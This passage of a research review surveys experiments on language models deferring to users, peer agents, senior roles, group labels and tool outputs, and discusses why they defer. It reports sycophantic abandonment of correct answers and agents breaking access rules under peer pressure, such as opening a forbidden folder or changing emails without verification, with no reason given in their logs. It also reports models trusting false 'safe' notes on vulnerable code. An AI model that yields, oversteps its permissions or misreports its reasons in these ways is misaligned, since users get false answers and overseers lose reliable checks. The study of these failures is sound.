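More forceful wording added little in the most direct comparison with claims that a model can't check. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from four companies. The pressure came from a simulated user rather than another agent, so the results may partly reflect the models' tendency to please users.

Each model first answered a question several times, and the researchers kept only questions on which it gave the same answer every time. The user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user's wording was the same in both cases apart from the answer and any book the user cited. The researchers could therefore measure how readily a model gave in separately from how well it distinguished corrections from bad advice, using the same d′ and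 criterion as in the earlier example of a decider's new instructions.

None of the messages included a reason. Plain disagreement ranged from "I disagree with that" to "That answer is simply unacceptable". In other messages, the user claimed expertise, from working in the field to being a recognised authority, or named a textbook that supposedly supported them. Others repeated the same sentence up to five times. Four people rated how much pressure each graded statement put on the listener.

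| Model | Gave in to a wrong user, across kinds of pressure | Effect of a stronger statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% | gave in less |
| Ministral 3B and 8B | 53–81% | no clear effect |
| Ministral 14B | 53–81% | gave in more |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | no clear effect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | no clear effect |

The 53–81% range covers the three Ministral models together. For GPT-6 Luna, each additional point on the raters' scale roughly halved the odds of giving in. If a mild statement succeeded 20% of the time, one rated a point stronger would succeed about 11% of the time. This estimate applies whether the user was right or wrong, so emphasis would also have made Luna less likely to accept a valid correction. The overseers in Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment also became stricter when an assistant made more elaborate claims of diligence.

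Citations had a larger and more consistent effect. Five of the seven models gave in more readily to disagreement that named a textbook than to plain disagreement. The shift in their criterion ranged from 0.23 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If a model gave in to plain disagreement half the time and its discrimination stayed the same, those shifts would raise the rate to 59% and 82% respectively.

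In DeepSeek and all three Ministral models, discrimination was also worse with citations than without them. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so recognising the real titles would have given a model an extra clue. A reviewer that writes "safe to merge, as the security guidelines establish" might therefore influence a decider more than one that writes "certainly safe to merge", if the decider doesn't open the guidelines.

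The finding about emphasis covers more than confident wording, because Basta and colleagues estimated one effect of strength across plain disagreement, claimed expertise and citations together. A "stronger" statement could be a firmer "that's wrong", a better credential or a more definite claim about a textbook. Their list includes one nearly pure test of a booster, "That's wrong" against "That's definitely wrong", which the raters scored at 3.5 and 4.5, but the main analysis combines this pair with all the others. The models had also answered every question consistently beforehand, and a model that is unsure of its answer may be easier to sway.

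In a second study, models that gave up correct answers under pressure did not necessarily take actions they weren't allowed to take. The same seven models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. In 960 conversations each, five of them never made the change without valid verification, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up almost every correct answer under pressure.

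Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. The agents could see the system's report, so they did not have to decide whether to believe the user. A model that sees a failing test next to a confident review is in a similar position, and confident wording may matter much less there than it would if the model had only the review.

### Insistent teammates and teammates who change course

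Forceful messages from other agents can also backfire. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment with an agent on a simulated finance team. The agent's instructions barred it from a folder that held a file it needed. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with scripted messages from ten teammates. The article is a vendor's own account, written for an outside publication, and it recommends a Check Point product. Laurmaa describes the model only as a leading frontier model.

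In the first series of tests, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs when nobody tried to persuade it. It did so in 11% of runs when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and that several of them had already read the file, and in 17% when a teammate asked it to return a favour. The rate was 9% when teammates argued that the benefit outweighed the downside, an argument the agent answered by calling the rule "categorical".

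Teammates had the opposite effect when they changed their own behaviour without making an argument. They first agreed to respect the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. In the main series, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight. Laurmaa ran each condition hundreds of times, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

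But the comparison doesn't separate confident wording from content. The insistent teammates also made a factual claim that should have led the agent to open the folder more often if it had believed them. The agent may have resisted their tone, distrusted the claim or recognised the message as an attempt at persuasion. The reversals, by contrast, gave it several examples of teammates who had started out with the same view of the rule. A message that said only "I'm certain we may open it" would have been a better test.

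The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed, but it never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation at all. When Basta and colleagues asked their models directly whether the user's message had changed their answer, most of those that had given in answered yes, though human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the replies. A decider's log that doesn't mention the reviewer's certainty is therefore poor evidence that the certainty had no effect.

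### Whether anyone has isolated the wording

None of these experiments fully separates confident wording from everything that comes with it.

| Study and manipulation | Models | Effect | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: phrases before the model's own answer | Five GPT-3 versions, GPT-4 | Hedges beat boosters, by 3 points in GPT-4 | No verdict to accept; some phrases presuppose the truth |
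| Dhayalkar: one estimate in four wordings | Eight open models, up to 9B | Wording changed the weight in most models; assertive and hedged often had similar effects in simulations | The prompt also described the speaker as confident or unsure |
| Bause and colleagues: none; confidence measured from beliefs | Included GPT-5.4 Mini | Relatively confident agents had more influence | Competence, better arguments, stubbornness |
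| *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*: style of argument | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Up to 7 points lost on some questions by 14B, little or nothing by 7B | Different arguments and claims of expertise |
| Basta and colleagues: strength of a user's statement | Seven, including GPT-6 Luna | One model gave in more, two gave in less, four showed no clear effect | Emphasis combined with credentials and citations |
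| Laurmaa: insistent teammates | One unnamed frontier model | Rule-breaking fell from 33% to 11% | A claim that the rule no longer applied |

Dhayalkar's design comes closest to isolating the effect of confident wording. It keeps the claim, the estimate and the model's earlier answer fixed, gives no reasons and includes a check for length. Its main flaw is that the assertive message contains two signals, the speaker's "I'm certain" and the prompt's remark that the speaker "seemed highly confident". A follow-up could repeat the test without that remark. The hedged speaker also admits to guessing, so the two messages differ in evidence as well as tone, and a sensible model should give a guess less weight.

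A better test would also need neutral wording changes for comparison, because models can change their answers for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* cites earlier work in which the order of the options alone strongly biased models' choices. If replacing "probably" with "certainly" changes 4% of merge decisions, and replacing "this change" with "the change" also changes 4%, the first result is weak evidence that confidence affects decisions. The test would need to show that "certainly" moves decisions consistently towards merging, and by more than an irrelevant edit does.

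There is least evidence on how current models respond to other agents' verdicts. The test that best isolated the effect of wording used small, older models that replied only with a number. The GPT-6 models faced a user who gave no reasons, while Check Point's frontier model faced teammates who wanted it to break a rule. A reviewer's "certainly safe to merge" differs from both cases because it comes from an agent whose job is to report and asks for nothing improper. These stronger models showed resistance in their tests, but they may not resist a message that gives them less reason for suspicion.

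## Other signals that make a model defer

If five senior reviewers write "certainly safe to merge" and the decider merges, the word "certainly" is only one possible reason. The decider may have responded to the number of reviewers, their titles, a label marking them as the same kind of model, or their approval of the change rather than a warning about it. Researchers have tested each of these signals, mostly with messages without confident wording, and each can change a model's decision.

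### How many agents agree

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark that tests whether a group changes the answer a model would give alone. Eleven models answered 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions alone, then again after reading scripted answers from six other agents, who were either all right or all wrong. In two further versions, the model first saw how the six had answered earlier questions. In one, a group with a good record then gave a wrong answer, and in the other, a group with a bad record gave the right one.

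The conformity rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly in a group. For the largest model in each of five families, all from before 2025, it averaged 23.5% when the six other agents were wrong and 31.3% when they were wrong after a good record. It was highest, at 47.2%, when the other agents were right after a bad record. This last figure hardly measures conformity, since the models rejected an answer they would have given alone, apparently because it came from agents with a bad record.

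In that last version, Llama 3 70B lost 69.9% of its right answers when all six agents had a bad record and 32.6% when only three did. Cutting the history from five earlier rounds to one made much less difference. A lone dissenter didn't always help. In one version, Qwen2 72B lost more right answers when one of the six agents disagreed with the rest (39.9%) than when all six agreed (30.0%).

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* uses the same before-and-after method to test whether a group corrects as many answers as it spoils, which matters more for a decider. It counts *harmful revisions* (right to wrong) as a share of the answers that were right at first, and *beneficial revisions* (wrong to right) as a share of those that were wrong at first. Four small open-weight models from 2024 answered 2,500 questions, read the bare answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the comparison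 condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Harmful revision: mixed peers | Harmful revision: all peers wrong | Beneficial revision: mixed peers | Beneficial revision: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
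| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 19. Part of this gap comes from the comparison condition, in which the right answer already had the most votes. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, right or wrong, so its two increases differ only because their baselines differ. The other three models still switched to a unanimous group's answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers suggest that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, and that seeing an answer without reasons does little to help it solve them.

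Suppose a model is right 60% of the time alone, and the group's errors are unrelated to its own. At the average rates, the model fixes 51.5% of its wrong answers when the group is right and abandons 62.9% of its right answers when the group is wrong. Seeing the group's answers then improves the model's accuracy only if the group is right more than about 65% of the time. If the model always copied the group, the threshold would be 60%.

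The models could change their answers without being convinced. They reported slightly less confidence after adopting a unanimous group's answer than after revising their answer when the group was split.

In the same study, some peers had titles such as "team leader". Giving one peer in a mixed group a title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6%. When the number of titled peers rose from one to five, revisions towards their answer rose by about 30 percentage points if it was right and 28 if it was wrong. But the untitled peers always backed the opposite answer, so adding titled peers also turned a minority of one into a majority of five. The increase may therefore be due more to the number of peers who backed the answer than to their titles.

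### Rank, membership and a stake in the outcome

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, avoids this problem by having one person at a time disagree with an agent. The agent plays a senior associate at an audit firm who estimates how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, management has recorded $850,000, while the audit team expects $1.9 to $2 million. After the agent gives its estimate, it receives a message saying that someone has reviewed the figure and considers it too high or too low. The message, which gives no reason or new evidence, comes from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of the agent's rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer.

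Wang tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning level. The paper measures how far the estimate moved as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the middle of the team's range. In the example, the gap is $1.1 million, so a move of 10 percentage points is $110,000. The table shows the average move for each model at one reasoning level, first after "too high" and then after "too low". Negative numbers are moves towards management's figure.

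| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol (low effort) | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
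| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (reasoning) | −41 / +33 | −30 / +25 | −49 / +41 | −6 / +9 |

Some models would have changed their estimates anyway, so Wang also sent a neutral request to confirm or revise the figure. Qwen moved by 15 points on average after that request, so its results should be read with caution. The partner's disagreement moved the estimate significantly more than the neutral request did in nine of the twelve settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 settings, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it, while Haiku did in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

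Models varied widely around the averages. The partner moved Astra's estimate by 4 points in the requested direction and Gemma's by 68. Rank strongly affected Sonnet, which changed its estimate in 75% to 100% of trials for the partner and in 6% or fewer for a colleague. Opus and Sol responded about equally to both. Almost all of the movement by the GPT-6 models and Opus was towards the more cautious figure.

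Wang added the outside reviewer to test whether agents defer to members of their own firm. If they did, they should have resisted the reviewer as they resisted the CFO. But no setting moved significantly less for the reviewer than for the colleague, and Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved more. Wang concludes that agents distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. But the reviewer also differed from the CFO in being described as an auditor conducting an official quality review, which is a reason to listen whatever the reviewer's stake.

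Obvious incentives made agents defer less. When the partner mentioned a coming promotion, or the CFO mentioned a job opening, agents moved less than when the message included a scheduling remark of similar length. Many agents called the hint a threat to their independence. Both hints also praised the agent, and in several settings the praise alone may explain why agents moved less.

The cases have no correct estimate, so these results show whom the agents follow but not whether this made them less accurate. A partner also directs the work, so an agent may reasonably take a partner's comment as guidance, although the comment contained no information about unpaid bills. The agents could respond to evidence. When Wang supplied documents supporting management's explanation before the first estimate, the estimates in most settings moved 20 to 70 points towards management's figure.

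### Agents presented as the model's own kind

Labels can affect a model even when they don't indicate who is likely to be right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the answers of seven peers, who all chose the same wrong option. They counted how often a model switched from its own answer to that option. In one version, the prompt assigned the model to a blue group and its peers to the blue or the green group, without explaining what the colours meant. In another, the peers were AI assistants or humans, and in a third, they were models of the same family or GPT models.

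Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate averaged 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. The meaningless colours produced the biggest drop, to 4.2% for peers of the other colour. The rate for human peers, 11.8%, was not significantly below the baseline. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may explain this, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human. A 1990 experiment with human participants inspired the design. Its corresponding figures were 32% without groups, 58% for the participant's own group and 8% for the other group.

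When the majority belonged to the model's own group and an eighth agent from the other group gave the right answer, the models adopted the majority's wrong answer 21.4% of the time, more often than with no dissenter. So if three Claude reviewers approve a change and a GPT reviewer objects, a Claude decider might become more willing to merge because the objection comes from a GPT model. This is a guess, since the experiment did not include current Claude models.

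When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, most of the effect disappeared. The rates were 6.7% without labels, 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and the differences were no longer significant on average. A model that reasons before it answers may therefore be much less sensitive to these labels. The lower rate for the other group doesn't show that the models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the majority was wrong in every trial and a model that distrusts the other group would presumably reject its right answers too.

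A label that sounded relevant had a larger effect than most of the group labels. The models adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time when peers were described as "safety-aligned", compared with 6.2% when the description omitted that credential. Yet the tasks were judging line lengths, recalling science facts and solving logic puzzles, and being safety-aligned doesn't make an agent better at those.

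### Output from a tool or a record

In agent systems, a verdict may come from software with no personality or title. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, asked agents to sort research papers into 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. On request, the tool returned a subject and a confidence score. It could also return an anomaly score, meant to flag subjects it had probably got wrong.

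With Qwen2.5 7B as the agent, the final answer matched the tool's between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time, depending on the kind of paper. In 83% of cases the agent called the tool once, accepted the subject it returned and never requested the anomaly score. Agreement rose with model size, from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version to 97% for the 3-billion version and 98% for the 7-billion version.

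Much of this deference was sensible, although Wang and Vemuri call it blind. On papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the tool was right 71% of the time, while the 7B agent without the tool was right 42% of the time. On papers whose neighbours mostly did not, the tool was right 30% of the time and the agent 16%. The smallest model that could use the tool disagreed with it more often and, as a result, scored 12 to 28 points below it, so part of the apparent growth in deference is growing skill at using a better source.

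The researchers also calculate that choosing the best available answer for each paper would have added 12 to 22 points at 7B. But some of those answers came from a separate agent with a tool the deferring agent lacked. When the researchers used the usual warning signs to predict which papers needed another answer, they recovered at most about a third of the possible gain. They had also prompted the agent to consult its tools before answering, and they tested only small models from a single family.

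Evidence of over-deference is stronger when a model does well without help and worse with it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The models read the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some conditions, they also read a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half the entries in that record, so for 24 outdated standards the line wrongly read "in force".

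Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors from the documents alone, but only 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B's from 13 to 0. Shah and colleagues then presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude now caught most of the errors the record had made them miss, although the improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Since the content of the line had not changed, its apparent authority must have accounted for much of the effect.

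However, once the models trusted the record less, they also raised more false alarms about standards that were still in force. When the record was complete, they caught nearly every outdated citation and were right to follow the record.

### "Safe" and "unsafe"

The faulty record misled the models by giving an all-clear. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models check such reassurances less carefully than warnings. They gave models functions from real software, each in a version with a security flaw and a version with the flaw fixed, and asked whether each version was vulnerable or safe. The models could read the code and also received notes from an analysis program. Some notes on the flawed version falsely stated that the missing safety check was there, and some on the fixed version falsely stated that the check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with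 true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone could not explain any difference in the models' judgments.

With DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model, the false reassurance lowered detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%. The false alarm raised accuracy on fixed code from 67% to 79%, because the model looked at the line in question and found the check. The model disputed the false alarm in at least 80% of its answers and the false reassurance in at least 28%.

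Accuracy can hide this pattern in a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable, since an alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false claim pulled verdicts towards itself:

*shift = share of verdicts matching the claim after false notes − share matching it after true notes*

The researchers wrote down a prediction and then tested seven more models from four companies. On average, false reassurances shifted verdicts by 0.11 towards "safe", while false alarms shifted them by 0.06 *away* from "vulnerable". The difference between the two shifts, calculated from unrounded values, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). After false reassurances, the share of flaws missed rose by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's eleven configurations.

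Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-Plus were exceptions. Kimi K2.6 labeled most functions vulnerable and responded to neither kind of note. Qwen-Plus disputed reassurances more often than alarms and was not misled in the main test, but false reassurances lowered its score by 11 points on a later set of functions.

When Liu and Gao had the DeepSeek model check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it had accepted false reassurances mostly because it didn't check them. It also rejected 45% of the *true* concerns in this check, which suggests a general scepticism about warnings. Accepting false reassurances and dismissing true warnings would both bias a decider towards merging.

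Every approval is a reassurance, and in the merge case the reviewer wrongly approves 90 unsafe changes out of every 1,000 it sees. If a decider read the code of all 90 and caught flaws at the DeepSeek model's rates, it would catch about 68 if the reviewer's notes were true and 58 if they were falsely reassuring, so about ten more bad changes would go live. A decider that read only the report would catch none. A false alarm usually gets someone to look at the code, which reveals the mistake. Designers who require an agent to justify a rejection but let it approve with a single word are asking for evidence only for rejections, where models already tend to look for it.

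Some models treat good news differently. In Wang's audit experiment, the GPT-6 models and Opus accepted unsupported claims that a reserve was too low, a kind of alarm, but almost never accepted claims that it was too high. The results may differ because Liu and Gao tested no GPT or Claude models, and because their notes made specific claims about code while Wang's challengers gave only an opinion. The auditor role may also matter, since the profession expects auditors to distrust a client's optimism.

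### When following a signal is no mistake

A majority is strong evidence if its members reached their answers separately, but much weaker if they copied one another. The models in the peer experiments usually had no way to check which was true. Following six agreeing peers was not foolish in itself, and the models erred because the experimenters had made the peers give wrong answers.

Rank is evidence that a verdict is correct when people earn it by being right, or when it gives them access to information that others lack. Both may well be true of a human audit partner. An agent called "senior reviewer" may have the title only because a developer typed it into a prompt, and the title then deserves no weight until someone has compared that agent's verdicts with the outcomes. Rank can also include the right to give instructions, but an agent can carry out a partner's decision while leaving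 its own estimate on the record.

Most of Wang's agents were right to be wary of the CFO, because a stake in the outcome is a good reason to discount an unsupported claim. But the models that trusted models from their own family more were mistaken. Models from the same family are more likely to share blind spots, so their agreement should carry less weight, and a second opinion from a different family usually adds more.

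An agent is right to follow a tool that is more accurate than it is when it has no particular reason to doubt the tool in the case at hand. The agent with 42% accuracy, whose tool had 71% accuracy, was in that position on most papers. If it made a mistake, it was that it never requested the anomaly score.

The source's error rates determine whether its reassurances or its alarms need closer checking. The reviewer in the merge case approves 30% of unsafe changes but rejects only 5% of safe ones, so its warnings deserve more trust than its approvals. Many code analysers have the opposite fault. If one flags 95% of vulnerable functions but also 60% of sound ones, an alarm multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by only about 1.6, while a "safe" result multiplies the odds that it is sound by eight. A decider would be right to accept this analyser's reassurances and question its alarms.

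## Explanations of why models defer

A decider that drops its own view and merges a change may have doubted itself, followed a habit from training or never tried to check. Each explanation predicts something different about when models defer:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model is unsure and treats the message as information | It defers more as its own confidence falls |
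| Text in the prompt overrides what the model knows | It gives up answers it knows, whoever makes the claim |
| Training on human preferences rewards agreement | Tuned models defer more than the base models they came from |
| The model can't check, or checking takes effort | It defers less when it has the evidence |
| Deferring is usually right | It defers more to reliable sources and goes wrong in unusual cases |

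Several of these can be true at once, so the most useful experiments are those in which the predictions differ.

### Doubt about the first answer

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models yield more when they are unsure. They asked seven models each ten-option question 50 or 100 times and measured how widely the answers spread, using entropy:

*entropy = −sum over options of (share of answers × log₂ of that share)*

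A model that always picks the same option has an entropy of 0, and one that splits 90 to 10 between two options has an entropy of 0.47. The model then chose among four of the options, and a user suggested a fifth, which was always wrong.

On economics questions, the models switched to the suggestion 10% of the time on average when their entropy had been 0, and 38% of the time when it had been higher. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 29% and 40%. GPT-5.4 showed a clear difference on business questions (14% and 30%) but almost none on diagnosis (17% and 18%). Doubt therefore explains some of the switching, but the models also switched a good deal when they showed no doubt.

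The researchers call that remainder "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training. But they did not compare models with and without such training, so any of the other explanations could account for it. Some uncertainty may also have gone undetected, because a model that gives its most likely answer with 98% probability will still give 50 identical answers in a row 36% of the time.

### An adviser of stated accuracy

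*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give advice the right weight. The researchers told each model how accurate its adviser was, so that they knew how much weight the advice deserved. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave it the answer of a fictitious adviser model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

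The second prompt also either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". A model can't remember an answer that its prompt leaves out, so the researchers could measure its confidence and then ask again as if it had never answered, which isn't possible with human participants. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions, and calculated its confidence from token probabilities rescaled to match its accuracy.

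Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden from it, and 39% of the time when that answer was visible. It also switched less often when it had been more confident and when the adviser was less accurate, as we would expect if it treated the advice as information.

But it gave opposing advice far too much weight. With two options, Bayes' rule has a simple consequence: a model should switch only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma, with its first answer hidden, switched at much higher levels of confidence:

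| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if its own confidence is below | Usually switched if its own confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

According to the prompt, 50% was random chance, so the adviser in the first row was no better than chance. Gemma still usually followed that adviser when Gemma's own confidence was, for example, 70%.

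Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice raised it 1.1 times as much as the rule prescribes. GPT-4o's figures were 2.4 and 1.1. Being unsure would not give a model reason to weigh disagreement so much more heavily than agreement, so doubt helps explain which answers a model gives up, but not why it gives them up so easily. The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may weigh advice differently.

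### Text in the prompt against stored knowledge

In a knowledge-conflict experiment, researchers first find questions that a model answers correctly without help, which shows that it learned the answers in training. They then ask the same questions alongside text that contradicts those answers. If the model switches, it has followed the text over what it learned. Researchers can also change the text's stated author to test whether the source matters.

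In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran such a test on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each false claim supported the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. They attributed the claims to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

False claims from all these sources changed the models' answers, so models can defer even when there is no user to please. Credible sources had much more influence than the user's opinion, and a source's influence rose with its stated accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that switched mostly followed the source. The lookup tool was especially persuasive, but in most of the models, a user who reported the tool's output was nearly as persuasive.

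The models responded to how trustworthy a claim seemed, so the prompt does not simply override their knowledge. However, their only evidence that a claim was trustworthy was the prompt's description of its source. An orchestrator that introduces its reviewer as "our security expert" may influence other agents in the same way.

### What preference training changes

Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make a model more or less agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that it increases agreement when agreeing answers are more common among those the reward model scores highly than among the model's answers overall. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users in 30% of its answers. Training will make agreement more common if 45% of its high-scoring answers agree with them, and less common if only 20% do.

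Base models, which have had no such training, should show how much it contributes, but earlier studies of them reached conflicting results. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that this is partly because those studies counted changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how far a claim moves the model and also on how firmly the model held the answer. They measure the two separately:

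*lead = log(probability of the model's answer / probability of the suggested answer)*

*push = lead before the claim − lead after it*

Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1. A claim with a push of 1.5 changes its answer. After tuning, the model gives the two answers 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6, and the same claim has a push of 3. The model now keeps its answer and looks more resistant, although the claim moves it twice as far. (These numbers are made up.)

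Yao and colleagues examined 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also deferred more to a claim attributed to a professor than to one attributed to someone unreliable. They must have learned to distinguish between sources in pretraining, the first stage of training, because base models have had no other training.

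Models seem to become more likely to give up an answer in conversation during tuning. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every tuned model gave up more answers than its base did, at every level of certainty. When the user also suggested a different answer, most tuned models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues see this as compliance rather than a response to evidence. But base models have never learned to hold a conversation, so some may have kept their answers because they didn't treat the objection as a request to reconsider.

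In the merge case, a decider that reads "safe to merge" before forming a view is much like a model with a claim in its prompt. A decider that has already called the change unsafe, and then hears the reviewer object, is more like the model in conversation. If the results from these small models carry over, preference training contributes more to the second decider's deference than to the first's.

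A model that agrees in order to please a user should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models seek the user's approval in the moment. Preference training could still be a cause, because a habit that raters rewarded could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

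### Whether the decider can check

If models defer because they can't check, giving them the evidence should reduce deference. The results described earlier are mixed. Llama 3.3 70B yielded to users on facts but never broke the email rule when it could see the verification report, while Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on a faulty record over documents that showed the record's errors. The DeepSeek model in Liu and Gao's study could refute most false reassurances when told to check them, so it was able to check but needed a prompt to do so.

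Two of Kumaran and colleagues' follow-up tests come closer to a direct comparison. In one, they invented cities and put all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so the model could look up the answer instead of recalling it. The model changed its mind 33% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17% when it was visible, close to the 32.5% and 13% for real cities. But the lookup was evidently hard, since the model got only 76% of these questions right, and access to evidence may not help a model that can't use it reliably.

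In the other test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could always do on its own. The researchers sometimes showed it the wrong number and presented this as its own first answer. It corrected the error 74.5% of the time. When they showed it its real answer, which was correct, it switched to the wrong one 9% of the time. These figures average over supporting, opposing and blank advice, so they don't show how much each kind contributed. Still, the model sometimes accepted an error it could easily have caught.

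An experiment could test whether models defer to save effort by giving them all the same report and code and varying only the number of steps needed to open the code. None of the studies described here does this. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopted the majority's wrong answer about half as often when they reasoned step by step. This fits the effort explanation, but it fits the doubt explanation equally well, because reasoning can also make a model more confident in its own answer.

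### A habit that is usually right

Most of what a model reads in its prompt is probably true, and objections are often justified. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time, and its users object to 5% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An objection then lowers the probability that an answer is right from 75% to 27%, so giving up the answer is sensible even if the user offers no reason. When an experimenter objects to every right answer, an objection is no longer evidence of a mistake, and deferring to it is no longer sensible.

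This could also explain why models weigh opposition more than support. If people confirm right and wrong answers at similar rates but object mainly to wrong ones, only an objection gives the model much evidence about whether its answer was right. The rates in this example are invented, and checking whether they are realistic would require counting objections in real conversations.

If deference is part of a generally useful habit, models that defer less to false claims should also accept fewer corrections. Shapira and colleagues found this when they mixed questions a model had got right with questions it had got wrong, and suggested the opposite answer each time. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from a user and 27% when they came from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus deferred less to both sources and also distinguished less between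 them. System prompts that warned only against sycophancy toward users also made the models follow credible sources less.

The main evidence that deference is not a sound habit is how much models defer. Gemma followed an adviser that the prompt described as no better than chance, and the tuned models in Yao and colleagues' study gave up answers they were sure of almost as readily as guesses. A good policy would take into account the adviser's reliability and the model's own confidence. In *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, smaller models mostly deferred to larger ones, which is reasonable, but larger models gave way more often when the researchers rotated the answers, which should make no difference to who is right.

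Any mistaken deference can be explained as a good habit applied in the wrong place, unless someone measures how often the habit is right in the setting where the model works. If training never rewarded the model for tracking which peers were right, it may have little to go on besides how often deferring is right on average.

### Models that will not change their minds

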